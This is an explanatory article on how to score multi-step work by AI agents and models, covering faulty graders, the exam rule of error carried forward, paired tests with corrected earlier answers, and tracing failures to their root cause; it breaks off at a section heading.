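Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 was too generous to bad proofs. It gave one proof 7 out of 7 and called it essentially correct. When it had both the solution and the scheme, it found a false inequality in the same proof and gave it 1. Even Ma and colleagues' full system, ProofGrader, sometimes rewarded a proof for having the right sections and technical vocabulary when its central claim was false.

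Two other faults in ProofGrader affect how it marks early mistakes. When a model abandoned a wrong approach and then wrote a valid proof, human experts marked the final proof, but ProofGrader sometimes counted the abandoned attempt and gave almost no points. It also penalized some errors twice, by withholding the points for several results and also deducting points for a major error. This could reduce the score of a proof with substantial progress to 0.

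Despite these faults, the marks were useful for choosing between proofs. ProofGrader chose from 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, and experts gave the proofs it chose an average of 4.14 points. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62, while the choices of a judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

### When the scoring code is wrong

A verifier applies its rules consistently, but the rules may be wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report nine faults that they found and corrected in their own benchmark. In its 97 tasks, agents analyse data from industrial processes. At several points the agent must check whether the data are good enough for the next analysis, and stop or change course if they aren't. A program scores the record of the agent's calculations from 0 to 1.

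One fault in the benchmark made a perfect score impossible. The benchmark withheld some data until the agent declared that a condition had been met, but no method on the correct route could produce that declaration. The reference solution scored 0.706 instead of 1.000. A developer whose agent did everything right would also have seen a reduced score, and might have looked for a weakness in the agent.

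Scoring the reference solution is an easy way to detect this kind of fault. Peng and colleagues check that every reference solution scores 1.000 and that an agent that does nothing scores 0.000. But they point out that these checks can't catch a rule that is wrong in both the scorer and the reference solution.

Another of their faults shows how a wrong reference solution can survive testing. The solution was supposed to test whether a process's average differed from its target, but it compared every average with zero. If the target is 50 mm and the parts average 53 mm, both the correct test and the faulty one find a difference. The fault would show only if the average were close to 50 mm. It did not show in three control runs because none of the processes was near its target.

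Other faults gave agents the wrong credit for particular decisions. When an agent checked whether an analysis was allowed, the scorer counted the check as evidence that the agent had run the analysis, so a careful agent could lose marks. It also counted an analysis from an earlier stage as evidence of a later wrong turn. In 18 of 1,261 trials, the scorer missed a method because the agent had written the method's family name twice. It then wrongly credited the agent with holding back, in tasks designed to test whether agents stop when they should.

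Scoring a perfect solution and an idle agent tests only the ends of the scale, while partial credit depends on the scores in between. A tester could also score runs with known mistakes, including an early mistake followed by sound work, and compare the results with marks agreed in advance. Peng and colleagues found the fault involving earlier analyses only when human experts reviewed individual decisions. They also had three language models review the agents' final reports, but the models agreed only moderately with the experts. An automatic detector for fabricated results did worse. All 34 of its warnings were false, and Peng and colleagues left it out of the score.

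## Can a later step earn marks if it rests on a wrong result?

School examiners often apply "error carried forward" (e.c.f.), giving marks to a later step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong result. This stops a student from losing marks more than once for the same mistake, according to Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*. The rule covers only marks labeled "e.c.f.", so the exam board decides in advance which stages qualify.

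### One slip in a three-part question

Suppose a question asks for (a) the area of a floor measuring 6 m by 4.5 m, (b) the cost of tiling it at £30 per square metre, and (c) that cost with 20% tax added. Each part is worth one mark. A student works out 6 × 4.5 as 24 instead of 27 and does everything else correctly.

| Part | Correct answer | Student's answer | What follows from the student's previous answer | Strict mark | Mark with error carried forward |
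|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 27 m² | 24 m² | – | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | £810 | £720 | 24 × 30 = 720 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) | £972 | £864 | 720 × 1.2 = 864 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 0/3 | 2/3 |

A second student makes the same slip in (a), then miscalculates 24 × 30 as 620 and correctly adds the tax to get £744. This student also gets 0/3 under strict marking, but 1/3 under the rule. The marker has to compare the answer to (c) with 620 × 1.2, because the student carried 620 forward.

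A student's score also depends on how the question is divided into parts. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019), a set of specimen papers with instructions for examiners, separates marks for method from marks for answers. After an error, later parts can earn both kinds, but later work within the same part can earn only method marks. If each stage of the tiling question were a separate part with one mark of each kind, the first student would get 5/6. If the question asked only for the final cost, the same working would get 3/6.

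### What examiners accept as a carried error

Examiners usually need to see the working to award follow-through marks. Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025), for a mathematics exam that English students usually take at 16, allows these marks without working if the calculation has a single stage, because the examiner can check it. A longer calculation earns them only if the student shows the relevant working, even when there seems to be only one way to get the answer. An agent's trajectory often contains this working, but its final report may not.

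Pearson Edexcel also distinguishes between slips and wrong methods. If its mark scheme puts a number in inverted commas, as in "12" × 50, the student's number may contain an arithmetic error but must come from a correct method. If it puts a word in square brackets, as in [area] × 1.5, the student may use whatever value they believe is the area. In the sales report, the agent fetched profit instead of revenue, which is more than an arithmetic slip, so Turn 3 would earn its mark under the square-bracket rule but not under the inverted-comma rule.

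Follow-through work can also earn less than full marks. In one question, students fill in a table of values and plot a curve. A fully correct graph earns two marks. A student who correctly plots at least five points from a partly wrong table earns one, provided that at least two of the four missing table values were right. If each of the three steps with inherited errors in the sales report earned half a mark, the run would score (1 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.5, halfway between the 1/5 it would get with no follow-through marks and the 4/5 it would get with full ones.

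### How a program applies the rule

Some exam software already awards marks for later answers that follow correctly from an earlier wrong one. Inspera's *Applying Error Carry Forward in Numerical simulation and Symbolic math questions* gives the example of a chain of numbers in which each is double the one before. If the chain starts at 5 and a student enters 12, 24 and 48, the first answer is wrong, but the other two can still earn marks because each doubles the student's previous answer.

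A program that marked an agent's steps in the same way would need to:

1. Record which earlier results each step uses and how to calculate the step from them.
2. Extract the value that the agent actually produced at each step.
3. Compare that value with the reference answer and give credit if they match.
4. If they don't match, recalculate the step from the agent's own earlier values and compare again.

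If $f_i$ is the correct calculation for step $i$, $r$ stands for the reference answers and $a$ for the agent's answers, step $i$ earns credit when

$$a_i = f_i(r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}) \quad \text{or} \quad a_i = f_i(a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

In turn 3 of the sales report, the program would accept either the true total of 460 or the 45 that follows from the profit figures, but not 54.

As with the running sum, a marker should also accept the reference answer, to avoid penalizing an agent for repairing its mistake. Numbas, an open-source marking tool, lets the question's author choose whether to always substitute the student's earlier answer or to try marking without it first, according to its guide *Adaptive marking*. The International Baccalaureate gives the mark for a correct later answer unless the question told the student to use the earlier one.

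Recalculating a step doesn't reveal why the earlier value was wrong. Numbas' *Adaptive marking based on answers to other question parts* says the tool can't determine how a student made an error, so it can't tell a slip from a wrong method. *Automated marking of longer computational questions in engineering subjects*, a study at Newcastle University, found that marks weren't normally distributed when follow-through marking added no further penalty for fundamentally wrong solutions. That doesn't prove the marks were unfair, but a tester who thinks choosing the wrong data is worse than adding badly would have to add a separate penalty.

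### When the mistake changes the later work

An error can make the later work easier. Under the *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) from SQA, Scotland's exam board, markers keep marking after an error but give marks only if the work remains about as difficult as in the model solution. In one example, a student's copying error leaves no quadratic equation to solve, so the student loses the mark. An agent could benefit in the same way if a bad search filter returned 3 customer records instead of 3,000. Finding the duplicates among 3 records is trivial, so doing it correctly is poor evidence that the agent could have handled the full list. The recalculation in step 4 would still give the agent credit.

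Some errors lead to an impossible value. Suppose a student finds a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the next part requires doubling it. The answer of 1.4 follows correctly, but no probability can exceed 1, and a careful student would notice. The International Baccalaureate withholds the mark for the final answer in such cases. This is a reasonable compromise on whether an agent should have caught its own mistake, because it penalizes the agent only when the result is impossible. A program can easily check for probabilities above 1 or delivery dates before the order date. It wouldn't catch the error in the profit figures, because 45 is a possible sales total.

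An error can also remove the need for a later step. Suppose an agent has to check whether a customer is eligible for a refund, calculate the amount, pay it and send a confirmation. It misreads the purchase date and decides that the customer isn't eligible. Given that decision, it's right to skip the other three steps, so a literal version of the rule would score the run 3/4. But the agent hasn't shown that it can do any of those steps, and SQA says that students accumulate marks by demonstrating skills, so 0/4 seems fairer.

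When a question asks students to show that a stated result is true, SQA normally doesn't allow the last mark as follow-through. Correct work from a wrong value usually won't reach the stated result, and a student who reaches it anyway may have made a second mistake or forced the answer. An agent that must make a fixed set of software tests pass is in a similar position.

### Why agents' work is hard to recalculate

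The method works for the tiling question because each part has one right answer for any value carried into it, and the marker knows which earlier answer each part uses. Agents' tasks often lack one or both features.

Suppose the agent arranging house viewings in Berkeley searches for homes under $10 million instead of $1 million. To recalculate the next step, a tester would have to run the wrong search on the listings as they stood at the time, which may be possible with a saved copy of the database. But if the agent then picks five homes that seem to suit the buyer, the tester can't calculate which five it should have picked from the wrong list, because many choices would be reasonable. The agent might also have changed its plan after seeing the prices.

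Some later steps are still easy to check. A program can test whether each calendar invitation has the address and time of a viewing the agent arranged, even if the home is far too expensive. Error carried forward is therefore more practical for individual sub-tasks, such as sums, database queries and file conversions, than for a whole open-ended run. Where recalculation isn't possible, a tester can ask a judge model whether the later work was sound given the mistake. The tester can also replace the wrong value and run the agent again, but this tests how the agent continues from a correct value rather than the work it originally did.

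### An AI grader without the rule

In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) compared AI and human marking of 296 students' handwritten exam papers at ETH Zurich. Teaching assistants had instructions to recheck later calculations using the value the student had carried forward from an earlier step, and they typically gave full credit if the student then used the right strategy.

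The AI grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, had no such instruction. It received images of one exam page and the matching marking scheme, with a prompt to apply the scheme's rules for full and partial credit. If the student had made the mistake on an earlier page, the image didn't show the value the grader needed. Cvengros and Kortemeyer mention carried errors among the judgment calls that made the assistants' marks differ from the AI's, and say that writing every such case into the scheme would be impractical.

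On numerical questions, the AI gave the same mark as the assistants 65% of the time, compared with 74% on short written answers. Across the whole exam, it gave too few points on 24% of question parts and too many on 14%. A grader that ignores carried errors would likely give too few points on some parts, but the AI also misread handwriting and diagrams, and these figures don't separate the causes.

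### A judge that applied the rule too freely

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem. They collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school mathematics problems, converted them to text and had experts mark them. Four judge models then marked the same answers using the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme. A second human marked 50 of the answers for comparison.

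| Marker | Same mark as the expert | Two or more points away |
|---|---|---|
| Second human | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers. In 26 of them, the main disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave follow-through credit that the experts refused. In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini identified the mistake but cited error carried forward and gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

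Gemini's mark might have been defensible under another exam board's rules, but it didn't follow this marking scheme. Points were cumulative, so a student earned 3 points only if every step up to that mark was correct. The case shows that a judge may carry errors forward without being instructed to, but not how well it would apply that rule if the scheme required it.

Mao and colleagues also tested two other prompts. "Follow-Through First" told the judge to continue unfinished or unclear work in the student's own direction before marking what the student had written, which is different from error carried forward despite the name. The share of marks at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. "Verification First" was closer to the examiners' rule because it told the judge to find the first error and check whether later steps were consistent with it. With that prompt, the share was 34.8%.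 Neither prompt changed the cumulative scheme, so extra attention to follow-through could easily have made the judge more generous than the experts.

They attribute the gap to students making more varied and less predictable mistakes than AI models do. All four judges did better on 224 solutions that AI models had written to the same problems, and Gemini's share of large misses fell to 12.8%. To measure predictability, they gave a small language model part of a solution and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token in the next step. This averaged 0.11 for students' faulty passages and 0.33 for the AI models'. Rewriting 72 wrongly marked student answers in a textbook style still left 88.9% of the marks at least two points off, so untidy presentation probably wasn't the main cause.

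Unpredictable reasoning may make an answer harder to mark, but it doesn't fully explain the trigonometry case, where Gemini recognized the mistake and still gave too many points for what followed. Mao and colleagues attribute such cases more to scoring policy than to error detection. The same scoring problem could affect judges of agents, even though they may be more familiar with agents' mistakes than with students'.

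### Marking AI models' own answers

Of the benchmarks discussed so far, only Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task clearly applies the rule to AI models' own answers. The task suits the rule unusually well because every step is a single addition.

Proofs are a much harder case. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI grader to give AI-written competition proofs partial credit out of seven. The grader divides a reference solution into steps, divides the points among them and looks for errors in the proof, partly by checking for contradictions with the reference. Used alone, that check would often deny marks for error carried forward, because a step that follows correctly from a wrong result will often contradict the reference too. In the sales report, it would reject 45 because the reference figure is 460.

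Strict marking makes more sense for a proof than for a calculation. A student who gets a floor area wrong still has to do the multiplication that follows, but a false statement in a proof can make the conclusion easy to derive. If an AI model wrongly "proves" that every number in a problem is even, it may reach the required result in two valid lines and avoid the difficult part. Giving those lines full credit would reward the model for its mistake.

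## What happens if the earlier answers are corrected?

When a tester can't work out what should follow from a wrong result, they can instead give the agent the correct result and see whether it can complete the later steps. Correct earlier answers usually help, but not always by much. In a chemistry test of nine models, they raised scores by at most 5.5 percentage points. The difference was far larger in a medical test, but inherited errors can't explain all of it.

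### The same questions, asked twice

In a paired test, the model answers the same sub-questions twice. At each step, it is given its own earlier answers, right or wrong, in one run and correct earlier answers in the other. The tester marks both runs in the same way, and the gap between the scores is an estimate of how much inherited errors lower the model's score.

In the sales report, the tester would replace the profit figures with revenue figures before turn 3, and supply correct answers again before turns 4 and 5. An agent whose only mistake was choosing the wrong metric would score 1/5 in the own-answer run and 4/5 in the corrected-input run. An agent that made unrelated mistakes in turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 would score 1/5 in both. The test distinguishes the two agents without anyone having to calculate what should follow from the profit figures.

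The 4/5 shows what the agent can do with sound inputs, though. It isn't a mark for the run that failed.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives notation for the comparison. Let $q_t$ be the chance of failing step $t$ after the model's own earlier steps, and $q_t^{\text{clean}}$ the chance of failing it when all the earlier steps are correct. The cost of earlier errors at that step is then $q_t - q_t^{\text{clean}}$. As a rough approximation, the paper assumes that every earlier failure adds to the chance of a later one:

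$$q_t \approx q_t^{\text{clean}} + c \sum_{j<t} q_j$$

If every step is equally hard, with a clean failure rate of $\bar{q}$, this becomes $q_t \approx \bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$. With invented values of $\bar{q} = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, the chance of failure is 12% at step 10 and 31% at step 20. The paper gives no measured value of $c$. In practice some steps are harder than others, so a failure rate that rises during a run doesn't prove errors are spreading. The paired test avoids this problem because it compares each step with itself.

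Correcting the earlier answers removes the wrong values that a later step would have used, and it also removes the mistakes from the record that the model reads. The gap therefore includes both ways an error can spread, and the paired test alone can't separate them.

The gap also depends on which steps the tester includes. When *Omanic* (2026), a test of multi-step questions, reports error rates for the full chain, it leaves out sub-questions that a model can solve without the earlier answers. If correct inputs raise accuracy by 20 points on the sub-questions that need them, but half of the sub-questions don't need them, the average gap over the whole test is 10 points.

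### Two earlier designs

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a test of scientific programming, divides 80 research problems into 338 subproblems, each of which requires the model to write a Python function. For each new subproblem, the tester can show the model either its own earlier functions or "gold" ones written by scientists. Tian and colleagues expected the test to be harder when the model sees its own functions, because errors accumulate. They made this the standard condition because it is closer to how a scientist would use a model.

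Under that standard condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the whole problems. A model solves a whole problem only if it gets every subproblem right, so the second figure would be lower even if no error ever spread. Both figures also come from runs in which the model built on its own earlier answers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of inherited errors. To measure that effect, a tester would have to compare the 26.0% with the same model's subproblem score when it is given gold solutions to the earlier subproblems.

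These results are old, and the published version of *SciCode* already reported a better model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 7.7% of the whole problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now shows one subproblem score per model, measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single score can't show how much inherited errors lower a model's results.

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) reveals the correct intermediate answers one at a time. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. If a model gets this wrong, the tester asks again and reveals that she uses seven eggs. If it still fails, the tester also reveals that nine are left to sell. The question's minimum scaffolding level is the smallest number of revealed steps that leads to a correct answer, which would be 2 if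 the model succeeds after the second reveal.

They tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic and on questions about dates and times. The table shows results for three of the models on 61 questions that required the same sequence of skills: converting units, two calculations with durations, another conversion, and writing the answer in a set format.

| Model | Solved unaided | Solved after some steps were revealed | Never solved |
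|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Granite and Llama both failed most of these questions unaided, but Granite solved all the ones it had failed once it was given enough correct intermediate answers. Llama often failed even when only the last step was left. Wrong earlier values can't have caused those failures, because the tester had supplied the correct ones.

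An and colleagues tested whether extra attempts or easier wording could explain the improvement by replacing the revealed values with blank placeholders. Three models then solved only 7.6% to 14.4% of the questions they had solved with the real values, so most of the improvement came from the values themselves.

But revealing a value also removes a step from the task. A model that succeeds after learning that Janet uses seven eggs may have miscalculated that number the first time, or it may have calculated it correctly and then lost track of it. *STaD* therefore shows how much help a model needs, which is not quite the same as how much its own errors lower its score.

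The method also needs reliable intermediate answers, which limits the questions it can cover. An and colleagues had a larger model write the steps and kept a question only if that model could solve every version of it. On the hardest mathematics set, this removed 551 of 1,324 questions. Granite-3.3-8B scored 36.6% on the full set and 46.4% on the remaining questions, so the questions with reliable intermediate answers were easier than average.

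### Chemistry problems in three conditions

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, ran the paired test on current models and added a third condition. Their competition-level chemistry problems consist of linked sub-questions, each with a marking scheme that gives partial credit. The model answers them in one of three ways:

- It receives the whole problem at once and answers everything in one pass.
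- It receives the sub-questions one at a time and can see its own earlier answers.
- It receives each sub-question separately, with the correct result of the one immediately before it.

The second condition is an own-answer run and the third is a corrected-input run. The table gives the percentage of marks that five of the models earned when they received the problems' images.

| Model | Whole problem at once | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier answer | Gain from correction |
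|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 45.5 | 3.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.2 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

When they define the three conditions, Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two scores to error propagation and the gap between the last two to the burden of integrating the parts of a problem. These explanations seem to be reversed. The model depends on its own earlier work in both of the first two conditions, so the gap between them shows the effect of receiving the questions one at a time. Only the third condition shows what happens when the model's earlier answers are replaced with correct ones. The abstract also describes the first gap as a measure of integration, which contradicts the definition.

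The diagnosis depends on which gap is labeled error propagation. Under the paper's definition, GPT-5.6-Sol loses 5.6 points to error propagation, but the better estimate is 1.6. For Claude Opus 5, the two gaps happen to be almost equal, at 5.6 and 5.5 points.

Inherited errors explain few of the lost marks. Opus 5 lost 40.6% of the marks when it worked from its own earlier answers, and giving it correct ones recovered about a seventh of those lost marks. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 71.2% and recovered about one in 45 of them. Across all 25 combinations of model and input format, the median gain from correction was 1.2 points. Improving the models' chemistry would raise scores on these problems more than stopping their errors from spreading.

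The corrected-input run may have understated how much early errors hurt later answers, though. It supplies only the latest result, so a model answering the fourth sub-question may lack something it needs from the second. It also removes the rest of the conversation, which could help or hurt the model. A cleaner test would keep the conversation as it was and change only the wrong answers.

GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the answers, including its own. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it had the lowest whole-problem score of the seven models tested with images. A program checked formulas and calculated values before the judge saw them. A judge equally generous in all three conditions would have little effect on the gaps, but one more generous to some kinds of answer could distort them. Guo and colleagues say the judge agreed closely with human spot checks, but they don't give a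 figure.

### A collapse that begins at the first step

The largest gap comes from medicine. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides questions from a US medical licensing exam into stages that resemble a real consultation. The model first receives the patient's main complaint, then the history of the illness, then the results of a physical examination and any tests. From the history onward, it must name the conditions a doctor should suspect at each stage.

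They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's suggestions that were right with the share of the expected diagnoses that it found. A perfect score is 1. The model saw the doctors' diagnoses from the earlier stages in the corrected-input run and its own diagnoses in the own-answer run. These are the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model they tested.

| Step | Correct earlier diagnoses | Own earlier diagnoses |
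|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Choi and colleagues also report that o3-mini gave a wrong diagnosis in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered at a later step. They conclude that error propagation is a fundamental obstacle to using these models in clinics.

The first row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. Step 1 follows the main complaint, for which the dataset contains no diagnosis, so the model has no earlier diagnosis to work from in either condition. As the paper describes them, the two conditions should be identical at this step and give about the same score, but the score fell from 0.66 to 0.14.

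Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because o3-mini's overall F1 stayed between 0.69 and 0.72 when Choi and colleagues reran the corrected-input test with different limits on output length. The two conditions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the prompt or in how a program extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues report the fall at step 1 as part of the overall decline and don't explain it.

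Some of the later decline could still come from inherited errors. Suppose the unknown cause reduced every score to about 21% of its corrected-input value, as it did at step 1. The scores at steps 2, 3 and 4 would then be 0.16, 0.17 and 0.13, but the actual scores were 0.10, 0.03 and 0.00. On this assumption, inherited errors lowered each score by 0.06 to 0.14, much less than the published gaps of 0.62 to 0.78. But nobody knows whether the unknown cause affected every step equally.

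Another experiment in the same paper also suggests a smaller effect. On 75 cases, Choi and colleagues altered the most recent earlier diagnosis, for example by making it too specific or replacing it with an unrelated condition. The F1 of o3-mini was between 0.62 and 0.68, compared with 0.67 when the diagnosis was correct. If one wrong diagnosis lowers F1 by at most 0.05, it is hard to see how inheriting wrong diagnoses could reduce it to 0.10. A model that the researchers had trained on *ASCENT* was more sensitive to these errors, with an F1 of 0.15 after a diagnosis that was too broad, although it scored 0.63 after an unrelated one.

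The finding of no recovery in 275 failures is much weaker than it sounds, because the 305 "cases" appear to be individual questions and not patients. The full dataset has 3,078 questions from 1,238 exam cases, or about 2.5 per patient, so the 305 test questions come from roughly 124 patients. About 124 of the questions are therefore the last for their patient, with no later step at which the model could recover. Even if all 30 questions without a wrong diagnosis were last questions, more than 90 of the 275 failures had no chance of recovery.

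The first step of any paired test can serve as a check. It has no earlier answers to correct, so the two conditions should give the same score. A tester who finds a gap there should look for its cause before interpreting the gaps at later steps.

### What a corrected input can give away

Supplying correct earlier answers can also make a step easier than it would be for an agent that had made no mistakes. In the last turn of the sales report, for example, the agent must summarize the total revenue and the best quarter. If the tester supplies the correct answers to turns 3 and 4, the agent only has to repeat them, so even an agent that can barely add would pass.

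The label on the corrected revenue table also shows the agent that revenue was the right metric, which is what it got wrong in turn 2. If a later turn requires another report on the same metric, the agent can get the metric from the label.

Sometimes the supplied material contains most of the answer. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) tests models on questions about operating business software. In one condition, the prompt includes "oracle conclusions", which are facts from the correct answer and guidance on how to write it. One question is about counting the jobs that finished normally the previous day. To pass, an answer must name a particular command and three items in its output, and the oracle conclusion names all four. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can compose an answer when the reasoning is already done, which is the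 paper's purpose, but it would be a misleading way to estimate how much earlier errors lower scores.

A supplied answer can help even when it is wrong. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on tasks involving images and video. They gave each model correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers chosen at random, or no answers. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, correct answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%. But 10 of the 12 models also did better on these tasks with wrong answers than with none.

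Hu and colleagues suggest that an earlier answer, even a false one, can guide a model's reasoning by showing which questions to consider first and what form their answers take. Part of the rise from 41% to 72% may therefore come from this guidance rather than from the correct values. But wrong earlier answers lowered the accuracy of all 12 models on tasks that required identifying objects or judging positions, so the effect depends on the kind of task.

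The comparison between correct and wrong answers isn't fully even. When a correct answer referred to a place in the image, the researchers also drew that answer on the image as a box or a path, but they left the image unchanged when they supplied a wrong answer. The condition with no answers also differs from an own-answer run, because the model doesn't see any earlier answers of its own. Still, a tester could add a similar wrong-answer condition, much as *STaD* used placeholders, to estimate how much of a gain comes from the extra structure alone.

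Correcting every earlier answer may not be necessary. In the same study, supplying the single most helpful earlier answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying them all. That answer was rarely the one models found hardest to produce, so a tester can't find it just by looking for the hardest step. The next section covers how to use such a replacement to confirm which mistake caused a failure.

### Restoring the state of a robot's room

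In a chemistry problem, the tester only has to change some text. An agent's mistake may also have changed files, bookings or physical objects, and the tester has to undo those changes. If the agent arranging viewings in Berkeley has already sent invitations for the wrong homes, correcting the list of homes doesn't remove the invitations from the calendar. The tester needs a saved copy of the calendar, the mailbox and the listings as they would be if the agent had made no mistake.

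Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this kind for simulated robots in *HospitalBench*. An AI model controls a robot through chores such as counting surgical instruments, and each chore has five scored sub-tasks. Each sub-task starts from the scene the previous one left. To create correct states, the researchers wrote a program that performs the chore using the same commands as the model. If the model fails a sub-task, they plan to reset the room to its state after the program completed that sub-task, and let the model continue from there.

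They haven't yet tried this restart or run the planned clean-start control, in which the same model attempts each of sub-tasks 2 to 5 alone. The results so far come from 15 of 60 planned runs. A run ends as soon as the model fails a sub-task, which happened in 13 of the 15. The model passed the first sub-task in every run because the instructions spelled out what to do. It passed the first two in 8 runs, the first three in 4, and all five in 2.

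These figures come from the half of a paired test in which the model continues from its own earlier answers. Seven of the 13 failed runs ended at sub-task 2, so they don't show whether the model could have done the other three. They also don't show whether the state left by sub-task 1 made sub-task 2 harder. A result that is good enough to pass can still cause trouble later. For example, a robot can pass one sub-task by parking a trolley within 8 to 10 cm of its mark, but the next may involve gripping something on the trolley with at most a third of that tolerance.

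The missing controls could help explain one failure in the instrument chore. A card visible only at the start shows which of two pairs of forceps the surgeon is keeping, and in sub-task 2 the robot must take the other pair. Two runs failed because the robot took the pair named on the card. The model may have forgotten the card, or it may have preferred curved forceps, which the robot took in four of the five runs where it picked up a pair. Jena and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They have designed a check that runs a failed sub-task alone and states the necessary facts in a sentence, but they report no results from it. If the model still chose the wrong pair after being told which one to leave, forgetting would not be the explanation. If it chose correctly, forgetting would be more likely, although the sentence would also have made the task easier.

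The instructions could leak information about the earlier result. Jena and colleagues avoid this by setting the wording before the run, so the instructions give the trolley's intended position and never its actual one. The model has to use the camera to find out where the trolley is.

Creating the correct states takes most of the effort. The 15 runs cost about $31 at list prices, but the scripted robot has completed only three of the ten chores, and the researchers went through 26 versions of the instrument chore. A correct saved state must also include the positions of the robot, the objects and the simulated people who walk through the room.

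Even a perfect saved state may not match the agent's record of its earlier steps. In 16 of the 40 links between sub-tasks, the robot can choose between several valid options, and its choice determines what it must do next. If the scripted robot chose differently from the model, the model would resume in a room that contradicts its record. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a mismatch between record and environment can lower performance, although in their experiment the error was in the environment, not the record. The tester could replace the model's record with the scripted robot's, but the model would then be continuing the scripted robot's run rather than its own.

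## Can a scorer find the mistake that caused the others?

A scorer can often find the original mistake if the run is short and its log shows which steps used which results. In a favorable test, an automatic method identified the right step 72% of the time. On longer runs by teams of agents, even the best methods miss the exact step in about half the runs or more. This limits the usefulness of error labels such as Amazon's "prior_action_failed", because a person or program has to decide which failures to label this way.

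### Tracing a failure through a graph

The 72% comes from *AgentEval*, whose rule for inherited failures came up earlier. Guo and colleagues apply it in four stages:

1. A program reads the log and draws a graph of which steps used which.
2. A judge model scores each step from 1 to 5, in order. It sees the outputs that the step received, but not the scores of earlier steps, which might sway it.
3. A step fails if it scores below the pass mark, which is 3 for most kinds of step.
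4. A failing step counts as inherited if any step that feeds it directly also failed, and otherwise as a root cause. If several of those steps failed, the program blames the one with the lowest score.

The judge is instructed to score each step against the input that step received. A plan has no earlier output to work from, so the judge compares it with the user's request instead.

The last four turns of the sales report make a small graph. The scores here are invented.

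| Step | Uses the output of | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the figures | – | 1 | Root cause |
| B. Add up the total | A | 2 | Inherited from A |
| C. Find the best quarter | A | 4 | None, because it passes |
| D. Write the summary | B and C | 2 | Inherited from B |

A developer can start from the bad summary and follow the labels from D to B to A, where the agent fetched profit instead of revenue.

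If the agent had also added the profit figures incorrectly in step B, the labels would be the same, because the rule never labels a step as a root cause when the step directly before it failed. The rule therefore tends to undercount the agent's own mistakes. Here it would count only one of the two, so the share of steps free of their own mistakes would be 3/4 instead of the correct 2/4.

The rule can also fail to connect a later failure to the early error that caused it. Suppose the judge passes B and C because both do sound work on the figures they received, then fails D for presenting profit as revenue. No step that feeds D directly has failed, so the rule treats D as a root cause instead of tracing its failure to A.

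The judge doesn't seem to have scored every step strictly against its input. If it had, a step that merely inherited a wrong value would have passed, and most of the steps labeled "inherited" would be ones that had made things worse. In one published example, three steps after a wrong choice of tool scored 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3, but they scored 4.6, 4.3 and 4.1 when Guo and colleagues substituted the right choice. So the label covers some steps that scored low only because of a bad input, and probably some that were also wrong in themselves.

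*AgentEval* also combines the step scores into one score for the run, and this doesn't use the labels at all. It is a weighted harmonic mean,

$$Q = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i / q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $w_i$ is one more than the number of later steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In the small graph, the weights of A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 2 and 1. If A scores 1 and the other steps score 4, the run gets 1.7 out of 5. If D scores 1 and the others score 4, it gets 3.0. An early mistake costs more even when the later work is sound, and it costs more again if the judge marks down the steps that inherit it. This is close to the opposite of error carried forward. It's a reasonable way to measure how much damage a mistake could do, but a poor way to measure how much the agent did correctly.

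### How well the graph worked

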